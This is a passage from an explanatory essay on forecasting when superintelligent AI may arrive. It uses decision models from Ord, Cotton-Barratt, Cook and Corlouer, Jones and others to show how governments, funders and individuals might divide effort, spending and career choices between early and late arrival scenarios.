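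It is unclear how much a planner can infer from this about the date of superintelligence. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve steepened because delayed gains arrived together, and it should flatten again. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

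Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A planner who watched only loss would have missed most of the progress of those years. The opposite may be happening now, since the loss has broken its trend in 2026 while two broader indexes of AI capability have not. METR hypothesized in a research note of 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

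Other evidence of faster progress does not depend on loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted held-back data. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which it attributed to reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step. In the autumn, METR examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up, and the findings moved many people towards shorter timelines.

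Readers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may be the same one OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI agents were speeding up research in a self-reinforcing way, one might expect the pace at the frontier to have doubled twice, but each company seems to have had a single jump.

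These explanations imply different futures. If AI is speeding up AI research, each advance brings the next one closer, and an intelligence explosion could be near. If each company is instead making a one-time jump, progress would stay fast but steady.

Even a known speed-up leaves a wide range of possible dates. If a milestone was ten years away at the old pace, it is five years away at twice the pace, and anywhere from about three to eight years away across METR's range for the speed-up. But nobody knows how far away the milestone was at the old pace. If it was somewhere between 4 and 40 years, doubling the pace makes it 2 to 20. That range is half as wide in years, but the latest date is still ten times as far off as the earliest. Some researchers also think that superintelligence needs an idea that today's methods lack, in which case faster progress with those methods may not help much.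 AI's recent discoveries in mathematics weaken this objection, since they suggest that AI could help find the missing idea. The evidence from 2026 is a good reason to give the next few years more probability, but a much weaker reason to rule out later decades.

The abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they grow, according to METR findings reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

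### How far to trust the methods

In RAND's April review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues rate the reliability of different signals. (AI models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) They give their highest rating to the growth in computing power used for training, the amount companies are investing, and the direction in which forecasts have moved over the past five years. They give a medium rating to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. They give a low rating to forecasts of a specific year and forecasts of economic effects.

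The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, and a signal can score well on both but still be weak evidence about the date. Computing power is necessary for better AI but may not be sufficient. Of the high ratings, the one for investment seems the most generous. The companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest predictions, so their spending is hardly independent confirmation, and a company may invest just because it fears a rival getting there first. The shift of forecasts towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models. Metaculus' median forecast for AGI, for example, was about 2070 in 2020 and has since moved earlier.

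Forecasts of a specific year do badly partly because nobody can test them. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and AGI is a single event that has not happened yet. Forecasters who are good at predicting next year's test scores may not be good at predicting the next thirty years. In a study of 95 older predictions, which RAND cites, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Modest changes in the assumptions of mathematical models can also move the predicted date by decades. Cotra's 2020 model put the arrival around 2050, but with newer data the same kind of model gives a date around 2030.

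Forecasters can be scored on nearer milestones, one of which has just been reached. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. Two of the problems have now been solved, about fourteen years before the deadline. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, and an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as gw mentions. Alpöge guided the search for the first proof, so people may argue about whether AI solved that problem, but the more sceptical experts clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. Their forecasts for other kinds of work may be better. A dozen such questions in different fields would give planners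 a much better idea of which forecasters to believe.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry adopted this rate as a shared schedule, and investors and suppliers planned around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind its competitors if it missed the schedule.

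AI forecasts may affect the date they are trying to predict. Sarma and colleagues think that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which could bring the date forward, and that pessimistic ones may encourage complacency. Forecasts can also provoke regulation that delays the technology. The size of these effects is unknown. One researcher had worried that publishing evidence of rapid progress would bring a rush of investment, but saw little sign of it afterwards, though this is only one person's impression. Nvidia's share price did not jump, and the venture capital funds that took an interest were mostly too small to invest in the leading AI companies. A planner should at least treat an AI company's forecast differently from an outsider's, because the company's forecast is partly a statement of what it intends to do.

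### What a better forecast is worth

RAND wants governments and foundations to pay for better forecasts. But information about the date is useful to a planner only if it could change a choice. Suppose a ministry can afford one of two programmes. The quick one is worth 50 units whenever superintelligence arrives. The slow one is worth 100 if superintelligence arrives late but nothing if it arrives early. The ministry thinks there is a 30% chance of an early arrival, so the slow programme has an expected value of 70 and is the better choice.

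If the ministry could learn for certain which it will be, it would choose the quick programme in the early case and the slow one in the late case:

value of perfect information = (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 100) − 70 = 15

Real forecasts are worth less. The quick programme is the better choice only if the chance of an early arrival is above 50%, so a study that could only move the ministry's estimate to 20% or 40% would be worth nothing, however careful the work. Another study might have a one in four chance of raising the estimate to 60% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 20%. If the estimate rises, the ministry switches to the quick programme and gains 10 units. The study is therefore worth 2.5 units, which is the most the ministry should pay for it.

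A forecast is worth less to a planner who has an option that does well whether arrival is early or late. Suppose the ministry could choose a third programme, worth 80 if arrival is early and 90 if it is late. Its expected value is 87, so the ministry would choose it, and even perfect information would now add only 7 units. Neither study would be worth anything, because this programme remains the best choice unless the chance of an early arrival falls below about 11%, and neither study could lower it that far.

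Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made much the same argument without calculations in April 2025. She wants an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and thinks the danger has been clear enough for years to justify one. She would want a pause whether superintelligence was three years away or fifteen, so new forecasts hardly affect her plans. She suspects that any plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She also thinks people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game with a right answer. In her experience, these discussions lead some people to give up good projects that would peak in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. They treat a forecast's median date as a deadline, assume that a project unfinished by then will have achieved nothing, and forget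 that the same forecast gives a 50% chance of a later arrival.

People who replied to Elmore named several choices that do depend on the date. The date affects which American administration will make the most important decisions, and so which politicians a campaigner should get to know. It also affects whether a foundation should spend its money now and whether today's safety research will still apply to the systems that matter. One critic argued that even a campaign for a pause needs to know how quickly to use its people and funds. Others largely agreed with Elmore. They thought the difference between two, five and twenty years matters for decisions, but finer distinctions often don't.

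Sarma and colleagues write that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has little operational consequence. This is probably right for most planners, though some need a more precise forecast. It is true for a regulator whose inspectors need six years of training, because they would not be ready by either date. But the difference matters a great deal for an emergency plan that takes two years to prepare, or for anyone trying to influence a president who leaves office in January 2029.

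The calculation above also assumes that the person who receives the forecast makes the choice, but often the forecaster needs to persuade somebody else. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher then at OpenAI, at first gave this little weight. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), he argued that forecasters had already done the most useful work by showing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He and his colleagues had correctly expected language and image models to improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this had not helped them prepare very much. People still had to examine each new system as it appeared and coordinate with other organisations.

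Brundage later changed his mind because he came to believe that most policymakers won't act unless they see a situation as urgent, and that somebody has to explain credibly why it is. His example was the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. He still thought that many of the right policies do not depend on the exact date. But a forecast that wouldn't change specialists' own plans may still be very useful if it persuades a minister to start preparing.

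## Dividing effort between an early and a late arrival

A planner who accepts a broad range of arrival dates has to divide limited money and labour between preparing for superintelligence to arrive early and preparing for it to arrive late. Dividing them in proportion to the probability of each case is often a bad rule, because a year's work can do far more good in one case than in the other.

### When a year of work is worth most

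Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the timing of work to reduce threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects affects the value of that work. One effect, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help against it. He imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safe. It may turn out that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. In either case, the decade of effort would have achieved more later.

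The world becomes hard to predict within a few years, as Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought illustrates. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the main companies and technologies will be familiar. If it arrives in 2035, China may have built its own advanced chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies. Large language models did not exist nine years before the essay, and 2035 is nine years after it. Work tailored to the details of today's world may be of little use by 2035.

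Other effects favour starting early. One is what Ord calls course setting. For example, a movement that is training specialists when it needs generalists loses much less if it notices in its second year than in its twelfth. Self-improvement also favours an early start, because a degree taken near the start of a career can be used for more years.

Growth means work that leads to more work later. Money invested at a real return of a few percent a year will buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruitment can grow faster, because recruits find further recruits. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, although growth slows once a movement has reached most of the people who would ever join.

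His last factor is serial depth, the number of stages that must be done one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety research also has many such stages, a huge budget in the final year will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

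Ord concluded in 2014 that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most of the direct research until later. He thought specific research done then might be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth might be ten times as valuable. One reader replied that a movement needs something to gather around, and that interesting research would attract researchers, while talk about doing research would attract people who like to talk. Ord had already accepted part of this point, because he thought some early research was necessary to find out whether a danger is real and to give the subject academic credibility.

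That decade is now over. In 2014 the typical expert expected roughly human-level AI around 2040, about 25 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. Growth has less time to compound, and the danger is close enough to see more clearly, so his reasoning now supports direct research more strongly than it did in 2014.

### A formula for comparing early and late

Ord's factors pull in opposite directions, and his essay does not calculate how they balance. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a simple model to do this. He compared two problems. *S* is the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years. *L* is the same problem if it arrives later, between 20 and 70 years from now. The value of a little extra work on either problem, *X*, is

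*v*(*X*) = *p*(*X*) × *m*(*X*)

where *p*(*X*) is the probability that people will face that problem and *m*(*X*) is the probability that the extra work solves it.

To estimate *m*, Cotton-Barratt starts from ignorance. Nobody knows whether making AI safe will take a hundred researcher-years or a million. If every scale of difficulty seems about equally likely, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of the total resources, *r*:

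chance of success = *a* + *k* ln *r*

Here *a* and *k* are constants. Differentiating shows that one more unit of work adds about *k*/*r*. An extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 of them as on one that will receive 1,000. Work done today may also be badly aimed, so Cotton-Barratt multiplies by *n*, the relevance of a unit of today's work compared with one done when AI is nearly here. This gives *m* = *kn*/*r*. The constant *k* is probably similar for both problems, so it drops out of the comparison:

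*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)]

A result above 1 favours work aimed at an early arrival. The term *r*(*X*) counts all relevant resources that people will have put into the problem before they need a solution, including work by people who have not yet joined the field.

This formula assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total on each problem grows exponentially. If someone makes the total 1% larger today, it stays 1% larger for good, and with logarithmic returns this adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever AI arrives. What matters is then *h*(*X*), the work already done on each problem, because one more unit is a larger percentage of a smaller total:

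*v*(*S*)/*v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*)] × [*h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)]

For the inputs, he asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) | Chance of an early and a late arrival | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) | Relevance of today's work to each | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
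| *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*) | Total resources by the time of arrival | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) | Work already done | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median inputs, the direct-work model gives a ratio of 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work aimed at an early arrival is worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at a late one. The colleagues thought an early arrival less than a quarter as likely, but work on it was still more valuable, mainly because the late problem would receive ten times the resources. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at a late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two. He concluded that work aimed at a late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts attention and more work, and that people should choose it with that in mind.

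These results depend heavily on a handful of guesses. In the direct-work model, combining all the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining all the highest gives 153. The results also depend on the assumption that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of resources. If it rose with the square root instead, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be almost equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned about both problems and said he would hesitate to take the output at face value. It is easier to accept his more modest conclusion that neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other, so an unusually good project for one case will often beat an average project for the other.

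### The formula with today's probabilities

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought a late arrival much more likely than an early one. This is no longer true, so the formula is worth running again. The calculation below is an illustration, not an estimate of what anyone should do.

Cotton-Barratt allows the boundary between soon and later to move, and a boundary of five or six years is more useful today. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, which makes *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Kokotajlo forecasts a 63% chance that AI will match top experts by January 2033 and a 37% chance that it will do so after that, a ratio of 1.7. Suppose that *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) is still 1.5, that past work has served both cases equally, and that the total work ever done grows by 20% a year. If a late arrival comes twelve years after an early one, it will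 have received 1.2¹² ≈ 9 times the resources of the early one.

- With Ord's probabilities, the ratio is 0.25 × 1.5 × 9 ≈ 3.4.
- With Kokotajlo's, it is 1.7 × 1.5 × 9 ≈ 23.

Both favour direct work on an early arrival, though Ord's result depends heavily on how fast the field grows. If the field grew by only 10% a year, the result would fall to about 1.2.

The growth model may now give a very different answer. Much current safety research is on the language models that companies sell today, so past work may have done more to prepare for an early arrival than for a late one. If it has done twice as much, *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*) is 0.5, and the growth model gives about 0.13 with Ord's probabilities and 0.85 with Kokotajlo's. Even someone who thinks an early arrival is more likely than not could then have reason to recruit and train people for a late one.

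The formula also treats success as equally valuable whenever it comes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) drops this assumption. In it, two researchers separately estimate how good the future would be, provided AI does not take over, if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One rated the 2035 future 29% better than the 2027 one and the other rated it 54% better, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both also rated 2035 well above 2045, because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Dividing the 3.4 by 1.29 or 1.54 reduces it to about 2.6 or 2.2. The researchers say they might easily have ranked 2027 first on another day, so including this factor matters more than the exact values they gave it.

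Forethought also finds that the best division of effort between early and late arrival depends on what a planner has to allocate. Experienced researchers who can start at once probably have the most influence if AI arrives early, while there are still few of them. Money probably does more good if AI arrives around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years, with no time to train the people it would pay. Attempts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, look best if AI arrives later still, partly because humanity is then more likely to have avoided an AI takeover.

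### From one more unit to a whole portfolio

A ratio shows where the next unit of effort should go. A community dividing its whole budget should keep moving effort until the last unit is equally valuable in both cases. Suppose it has 100 researcher-years to allocate and thinks there is a 20% chance of an early arrival and an 80% chance of a late one. It gives *e* researcher-years to the early case. The late case receives the remaining 100 − *e*, plus *F* researcher-years from people who will join after the early date has passed. If returns are logarithmic and the work is equally relevant to both, the best division satisfies

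0.2/*e* = 0.8/(100 − *e* + *F*), so *e* = (100 + *F*)/5

If nobody else will ever join, the early case should get 20 of the community's 100 researcher-years, in proportion to its one in five probability. If newcomers will add 200, it should get 60. If they will add 400, it should get all 100. Hedging against an early arrival can therefore take most of a budget even when nobody believes an early arrival is likely.

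The calculation only covers work that newcomers could do just as well. They cannot go back and found a research field ten years before they need it, or complete the first stages of a long project whose stages must be done in order. Those tasks have to start now, even if they help only with a late arrival.

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, gives a more detailed set of weights. They start from a rough view by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the world. He puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Extra work goes further while few people are involved and the situation is easy to see, so tlevin triples the weight of the years before 2029 and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the weights become 44%, 24%, 19% and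 13%. The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest. The multipliers come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. But even multipliers of 2 and ½ would give the years before 2029 about a third of the total, twice their original share.

### How fast to spend a fund

Donors face the same choice in a different form, since money they don't spend this year can earn interest and pay for more work later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single fund that wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Stripped to its core, the model has three equations:

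d*M*/d*t* = *iM* − *x*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^*η*

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*R*(*t*) − *R*₀))) d*t*

The first equation describes the money, *M*, which grows at the rate of return *i* and shrinks with spending, *x*. The second describes the stock of safety research, *R*. Because *η* is less than 1, doubling a year's spending produces less than twice as much research. At Cook and Corlouer's value of 0.3, it produces only 23% more, which is a reason not to spend everything at once. The third equation multiplies the chance that AGI arrives at each date, *p*(*t*), by the chance of success with the research available by then, and adds up the results over all dates. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve that passes 50% when research reaches *R*₀, and *l* sets how steeply it rises.

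The full model adds a stock of influence over AI developers, which money can also buy. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The model also discounts later success by 2% a year to account for the risk of other disasters.

In most cases the best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the fund each year during the 2020s, while donors at the time were spending at most about 3%. For a hard safety problem, the best rate was at the top of that range if the median arrival date was 2030 and at the bottom if it was 2050. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success by 39% in one case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. Donors who expected a late arrival and a very hard problem therefore lost little by spending slowly.

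The S-shaped curve explains some of this, and is the model's biggest difference from Cotton-Barratt's. With logarithmic returns, the first units of work on a neglected problem are always the most valuable, but on an S-shaped curve they may achieve almost nothing. At a given steepness, the same small increase in preparedness adds 6.5 times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 4%. If humanity would be hopelessly unprepared for an early arrival whatever anyone did, it could make sense to save resources for a late one, when success was achievable. Cook and Corlouer found that this "wager" on a late date was only occasionally worthwhile, because it required a very low chance of success now, steep gains that were achievable within a few decades, and little risk of other disasters in the meantime.

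In another version of the model, the fund receives a warning of exactly when AGI will arrive. A six-month warning, during which the fund spent 10% of its money, raised the discounted chance of success by 36%. A one-year warning, with 20% of the money spent, raised it by 56%. These are relative gains, so a 30% chance would become roughly 41% or 47%. The warning is never false in this model, whereas real warning signs are likely to be ambiguous. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more beforehand. One likely reason is that the model makes last-minute research cheaper for a fund that has already built up plenty of research.

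The percentages are now mostly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer based the size of the fund on an estimate of all the money in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. More than half of that money was the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for as little as five minutes. In November 2022 he let nearly all of them vary at random and looked for the plan that did best on average. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. This result is more believable than 35% because it does not rely on knowing the median date or the difficulty. These rates were still higher than what donors were spending at the time.

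### How much should a whole society spend?

A fund starts with a fixed amount of money for AI safety, but a government first has to decide how much to take from everything else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least that large. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, *s*, satisfies

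*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

*η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. (This *η* is unrelated to Cook and Corlouer's.) American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which makes *V* about 180. With a 1% risk and a deliberately low *η* of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. Even this cautious calculation, which counts only people alive today, would justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

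Jones's full model gives much larger figures. His baseline assumes a 1% risk that comes in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The share rises to 16.9% if the danger is only five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Twenty years at 10.2% adds up to about two years' GDP, while five years at 16.9% adds up to less than one. In this model, a society that expects an early arrival should therefore spend more each year but less in total.

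When Jones drew the inputs at random in ten million simulations, the best share to spend averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in a third, mostly those in which the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, for example, the best budget would be zero. Each simulated society knows how effective its spending will be and when the danger will come. The 8.1% is therefore an average of the best budgets for many different worlds, which is not the same as the best budget for a government that doesn't know which of those worlds it is in.

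Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion by another route in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid an existential risk of about 1%, which is at the very bottom of the range of expert opinion. This is the most it would be worth paying to eliminate the risk entirely. No available policy can do that, so the figure shows how much is at stake rather than how much a government could usefully spend.

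The weakest part of all these models is their assumption about how effective the spending would be. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The case for spending at least something is strong, but the models cannot justify spending 16% of GDP rather than 2% until somebody has a better idea of what the money would achieve. A government could start with a much smaller budget and use part of it to find out.

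*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which lasts 18 months if development runs at full speed. When the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, the best plan usually devotes relatively more to safety near the start, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger still to come. In the main scenario, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project.

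Older economic models of growth and existential risk tend to find that a society should devote a rising share of its resources to safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption matters less to it. Gan gets a different result partly because the danger in his model ends when the 18 months do, so late protection has little danger left to reduce. Gan shows in *Risk Ceilings* that waiting can still be better if stronger AI makes safety research more productive or if early findings soon go out of date. Ord described much the same trade-off in 2014, but on a scale of decades instead of months.

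### Who is hedging too little?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that different groups are making opposite mistakes. He strongly urges governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for an early arrival. He thinks people who already work full-time on AI risk hedge strongly against an early arrival and may even have begun to bet on it. He sees many more calls for projects aimed at the next few years than for ones that need a decade, and he suspects that these specialists undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results.

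The models support at least the form of this argument. The value of extra work depends on how much others are already doing, so the same probabilities can justify opposite advice to a finance ministry that has done nothing to prepare for an early arrival and a research community that has thought about little else. It is less clear whether the specialists have focused too much on an early arrival. Ord says he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on, and tlevin suspects that the field's current division of effort is close to the one that gives 44% to the years before 2029. A careful count of how many current projects would still be useful in 2040 would help more than another model.

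Specialists can also defend a focus on early arrival by arguing that researchers who prepare for 2028 will still be available to work on other problems in 2035 if superintelligence hasn't arrived. Forethought accepts this but notes that some work for a late arrival has to start now. For instance, building a strong AI safety community in China will probably take a long time, and it matters most if superintelligence arrives late, when Chinese companies are more likely to be in the lead. Cotton-Barratt's model leaves out these connections because it treats work on early and late arrival as entirely separate.

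None of these models fully accounts for AI doing the research itself. If AI will one day do a hundred times as much work on a question as people can do now, today's research will add little. But planners can rarely be sure of this, and if there is an even chance that the extra work never comes or comes too late, today's research keeps about half its value. An unfinished project may also be worth more than these models imply. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong post, argues that people could hand a half-complete line of research to AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to study. A slow project could then be useful even if AI arrived long before people expected to finish it.

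Cook and Corlouer also assume that spending cannot change the arrival date, although some of the influence their fund buys might be used to delay it. They assume that one fund controls all the money, but many donors, agencies and researchers make their own decisions, often after reading the same arguments. Cotton-Barratt's figure of 3.3 described the value of one more unit of work at the time. If everyone had acted on it by moving into early-arrival work, the advantage would have disappeared once that work had grown to 3.3 times its original size, and any further move would have made the division worse.

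## How an uncertain date changes career decisions

A research community can assign some people to prepare for an early arrival and others for a late one. One person can't divide a career so easily, because most people hold one job at a time and changing direction takes months or years. For an individual, an uncertain date mainly affects whether to start useful work now or build career capital first (the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective).

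### Work now or train first?

Suppose a person who wants to help society prepare can take a job now and achieve 1 unit of good a year (option A), or train for two years and then achieve 2 units a year (option B). In this example, superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving at the end of year 1, a 30% chance at the end of year 3 and a 20% chance at the end of year 10, and work done after it arrives achieves nothing.

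| | Year 1 (50%) | Year 3 (30%) | Year 10 (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: work now | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3.4 |
| B: train first | 0 | 2 | 16 | 3.8 |
| A, if work after year 5 counts half | 1 | 3 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| B, if work after year 5 counts half | 0 | 2 | 11 | 2.8 |

Training (B) is better on average than going straight to work (A), even though there is an 80% chance that the person will wish they had chosen A. Most of B's value comes from the least likely date, year 10, which leaves eight years of work at the doubled rate. Someone who planned around either the median date (year 1) or the average date (3.4 years away) would choose A. If the late arrival moves from year 10 to year 20, the median stays the same, but B's lead grows, with an average of 7.8 against 5.4 for A.

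The lower half of the table adds a change in leverage, meaning how much a given amount of work can achieve. If the field becomes so crowded after year 5 that work achieves only half as much, A moves slightly ahead, even with the same forecast. The two options are equal when work after year 5 keeps 60% of its value, so the choice can depend on a rough guess about how many other people will join.

A third plan beats both. The person works for three years and starts training only if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then. This is worth 4.0, or 3.0 if late work counts half. The example overstates the plan's value, because anyone still waiting after year 3 knows that seven more years remain. In real life nobody would know that, and going back to school is harder with a mortgage. Still, the plan's advantage is a good reason to ask a university whether it will hold a place.

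In early 2023, a career adviser did a similar calculation for doctorates in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Taken literally, one public forecast implied that a six-year delay would leave a career with about 45% of its value, so a doctorate would have to make later work a bit more than twice as effective. The adviser thought the forecast was too unreliable to use this way. The adviser also thought the delay was overstated, because doctoral students do research and some careers require the degree, and that a person's fit with a particular subject and supervisor could easily matter more than the date. A commenter agreed that fit is important, but argued that if AI is coming sooner, fewer people should take doctorates, so the fit has to be better to justify one. These views are compatible, since fit can still decide most individual cases.

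### Projects that take years to pay off

In his essay for Forethought, Ord considers whether there is still time to write a book. He estimates that it would take about five years to plan the book, find a publisher, write it, and get it published, including a year or more after publication for it to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

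When Ord started writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should, because he thought AGI might be too close. He has since met many people working on the biggest risks who told him the book inspired them. After it came out, he believed there was no time to write another, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The 80% figure depends on Ord's broad timeline. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast, with its median of 2030, would expect a book begun today to come too late more often than not. The calculation also counts the book's whole effect in the fifth year. A book that influences readers gradually over the following decade would lose more of its effect, since AI could arrive partway through. Ord adds that safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing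 too late.

Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases. A person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so it can lose a fifth or even half of its value and still be the best choice. He gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income to those in the poorest countries. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that they have done thousands of times as much good as he would have done alone.

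### Planning around the important decisions

Most forecasts estimate when AI will gain certain capabilities. tlevin argues that people choosing careers need to know when the most important decisions will be made instead. Some of these decisions come before AI reaches a milestone, and some come well after it. For example, Greenblatt's forecasts imply roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But he places only 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029.

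The proposal spreads importance over the years in this way and then adjusts each period for leverage. tlevin calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". With Greenblatt's figures, it gives 44% of the weight to the years before 2029.

tlevin's example is a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028. It makes the graduate 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it makes no difference. The answer changes as the planning method gets more detailed:

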